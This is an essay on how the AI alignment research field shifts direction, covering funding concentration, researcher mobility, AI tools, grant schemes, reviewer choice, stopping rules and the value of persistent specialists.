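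Funding is more clearly concentrated. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, which several early alignment researchers once advised) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and the other funders in the digest gave about $150 million combined. Coefficient Giving's share was therefore nearly three quarters, and it should fall to a little over half in 2026 because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give hundreds of millions. These figures are partly guesses and count some money twice. The 2026 share may also be too high, because Manifund, a platform for small grants, describes Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks generally.

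A dominant funder could still support many different approaches, so concentrated funding matters mainly if grantees try to guess what the funder wants. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" In the life sciences, after a star scientist died, outsiders entered the subfield less readily if the star's coauthors held much of its funding, but that difference was statistically uncertain.

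Some topics require access to the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes such work as often difficult for independent researchers, but says the big companies have no advantage in many other kinds of useful research. Azoulay and colleagues expected insiders to take over after a leader's death in fields that depend on this kind of access, though their one test was inconclusive. In alignment, the insiders would be the companies' staff, whether or not they were early specialists.

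Alignment research is a young field, which should make its researchers more flexible. Few of them have spent decades on one method, and many of their skills, such as training and examining neural networks, are useful for several approaches. Neel Nanda's group at Google DeepMind could drop its main tool and keep most of its expertise. Reputation may also have more influence in a new field, because there are few agreed tests for settling arguments.

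Most early specialists are 10 to 25 years into their careers, so the gradual effects of ageing should be small. If the average age of a scientist's references rises by a month a year, a fifteen-year career adds only fifteen months. But leaders don't have to be old to deter newcomers, since the newcomers who entered fields after a star scientist's death mostly did so when the star had died at 60 or younger.

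Expecting advanced AI soon can also lead a young researcher to make the choices an older one would. In the earlier example, a scientist needed 7.5 years to make up for what they lost by changing fields. A 30-year-old whose current work is useful every year, and who thinks AI will take over the research in six, has as much reason to stay in their field as Lind did.

The effect of job security is also hard to predict. Newly tenured academics often took up new topics, but mathematicians who probably had tenure were less likely to leave crowded fields. Company researchers lack tenure and their managers can reassign them, so one person's attachment to a method should matter less than it does in a university. But a whole team could also end up following the employer's preferred approach, and those who disagree would have to leave. The individual cases fit both possibilities, so they cannot show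 which is more common.

### Why waiting for turnover cannot work

Replacing a generation of scientists takes thirty or forty years, but methods in AI rise and fall much faster. Google DeepMind's team set aside basic research on sparse autoencoders seventeen months after Anthropic's striking results with them, a change that didn't depend on researchers retiring.

Growth changes a field's membership faster than death does. If the number of technical researchers kept doubling every three years, today's researchers would be a quarter of the field after six years even if none of them left. But many newcomers learn the subject from today's researchers, so growth alone could just add people to the existing approaches. The field's direction therefore depends on whether its current leaders change their minds and on which topics newcomers choose.

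### Whether AI tools make moving cheaper

AI tools could make both groups more mobile by shortening retraining. If Lind needed one year of retraining instead of three, he would lose 6 units of output instead of 18 and break even after 2.5 years, so he should move even with six years left. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes this claim about AI agents in general but reports no measurements.

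The most relevant data come from Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, who followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 percent of them published in a field that was new to them, compared with 30.4 percent in 2022. The average size of their pivots had drifted down since 2011 and then rose after 2022. It rose most among the most established scientists, from 0.223 to 0.256, and hardly changed among junior ones. (These pivots are based on the fields that papers cite, so they are not comparable with Hill and colleagues' figures, which are based on journals.)

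Established scientists became more mobile while young scientists did not, the opposite of what most people take Planck to have meant. But this is weak evidence that AI tools were responsible. Young scientists' papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, so if the tools had made moving easier, the young should have moved more too. Scientists whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing were already exploring more widely before ChatGPT existed, though the gap grew afterwards. The sample also includes only people with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025, which favours those who were unusually busy then. Zheng and colleagues still found the rise after adjusting for the number of papers, and they do not claim that AI caused it.

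Established groups may be slower to use LLMs to reorganise their work. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined who did what on 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE*. After ChatGPT's release, fewer team members took part in each task, and each member did a narrower range of tasks. Teams whose members had worked together before changed much less than new teams. If alignment research is similar, its long-standing groups will probably be the last to benefit.

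Entering a field is also different from becoming good at it. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes the surge in mathematics preprints in 2026 as a gold rush, in which easier research attracts new people and lets them publish repeatedly. We can't tell from the surge how much the newcomers had to learn. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals using AI. Experts more often divided up the problem, steered the system and checked its output carefully, while novices more often handed the work to the AI and reviewed the results superficially. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to get less of the task done. An outsider might therefore use AI to write an alignment paper without learning much about alignment. AI could even make it harder to change fields,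 if it helps experts more than beginners.

No study seems to have measured retraining time with and without AI tools by December 2026, in alignment or any other field.

### Paying people to move and hiring from outside

The best evidence on paying scientists to change topics is Myers's estimate that even a small change takes four times the money. That estimate comes from biomedical grants, and a comparable attempt to attract scientists to alignment began only recently. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund that now has £27 million from governments, charities and companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

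Typical grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, so most would not pay for the kind of budget increase that Myers described. But many of the winners do not need to move far from their existing work. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, will apply the theory of incentives and information, which they already know, to controlling AI systems. Many newcomers similarly applied familiar methods to a new problem after a star's death. The fund is therefore a good way to attract people whose skills already fit, but a poor test of whether money can retrain people whose skills do not. It has not yet reported any research results.

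Nobody seems to have tested whether hiring outsiders changes the direction of a research group. After star scientists died, newcomers to their subfields wrote an unusual number of highly cited papers, which favours hiring outsiders. But papers far from their authors' earlier work are generally cited less. The newcomers also chose when to enter, so they may have done better than people whom a manager picks to fill a post.

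### Changing who judges the work

The idea of using reviewers from other fields has the best experimental test, the grant competition in which Boudreau and colleagues found that specialists gave lower scores. If only the closest experts had scored the grant proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in a ranking of 150. The choice of reviewers therefore matters a great deal, but outside reviewers are not necessarily better, because Boudreau and colleagues' evidence suggests that the experts' ranking was more meaningful, particularly among the best proposals.

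Using outside reviewers would probably not help the strangest ideas either, since both specialists and non-specialists gave highly novel proposals lower scores. They did so even when applicants' names were hidden, and averaging more scores will not help if most reviewers share the bias.

New funders could help more, because an unusual project needs only one funder to say yes. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that several large funders would make grantees less dependent on any one of them and cover for one another's blind spots. If each funder has a 20 percent chance of recognising and backing a good but unorthodox idea, the chance that at least one of five independent funders does so is 67 percent. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 23 percent. This problem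 is called the *unilateralist's curse*, and Lewars considers it a serious objection, especially in AI safety.

Lewars proposes having a handful of professional funders who compare notes. That would catch more mistakes, but the benefit shrinks if the funders all come to agree or if new ones hire from the same small pool of people, because their judgements are then no longer independent. He also expects less experienced funders to make worse grants at first. He acknowledges that the advisory firm and fund he runs could gain from his proposal, and he cites no test of it in any field.

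### Deciding in advance when to stop

A research group could agree in advance to drop a method if it fails a particular test by a particular date. For sparse autoencoders, the rule might have been to stop unless they detected new jailbreaks better than a linear probe. Experiments on business decisions suggest that it matters who sets the rule. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found that senior executives strongly preferred to continue with failing new products. Better information did little to reduce this preference, and neither did letting executives choose their own stopping rule at launch. A rule set for them in advance worked, and so did bringing in a new person to make the decision.

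A fixed rule can also backfire. *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) reports an experiment in which 128 business students considered a product with a disappointing market share of 23.75 percent. Students who were told that the product had to reach at least 25 percent were more likely to continue with it than students who had no such rule, apparently because the target seemed close. Without the rule, new decision-makers were more willing to stop than the people responsible for the launch, but with it they did no better. A research team whose method almost beats a simple alternative might make the same mistake, so a useful rule should also specify what happens after a near miss.

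The nearest example from research funding is ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy projects, whose staff can shorten, extend or end projects after they begin. Goldstein and Kearney (*Know when to fold 'em*, 2020) found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor results than to good ones. Goldstein and Kearney argue that such management can make research funding more productive if the funder also takes large risks at the start. Their evidence comes from inside one agency, so it cannot show how the same projects would have done if staff had left them alone. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of stopping rules on alignment research.

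### The case for letting specialists persist

The history of neural networks is the obvious argument against pushing researchers to change fields, because Hinton and others kept working on them until computers became powerful enough. A strict stopping rule in 1975 would probably have ended that work. But other researchers persisted with ideas that never worked, and histories rarely mention those people.

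Evidence on productivity also favours persistence. Scientists usually do better when they stay close to their earlier work, and the machine learning researchers who stayed closest to theirs published more. Alignment also needs people who do not follow the majority, because nobody knows which approach will work. OpenAI gives this as a reason for funding outside research, since today's dominant methods may not work on more capable systems. If ten people in a field of 600 pursue an unlikely idea, they make up less than 2 percent of its staff, which is a small share to commit in case everyone else is wrong.

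How much the field loses when a specialist is wrong depends on how many other people the specialist's choice commits. Vanessa Kosoy's organisation has two staff, so the field loses little if her theory fails. The head of a large company's alignment team can be equally sincere and equally wrong, but decides what dozens of people work on and which newcomers get hired. Funding to change direction, outside judges and stopping rules make most sense for people in that position, and least for a lone researcher with a small grant.
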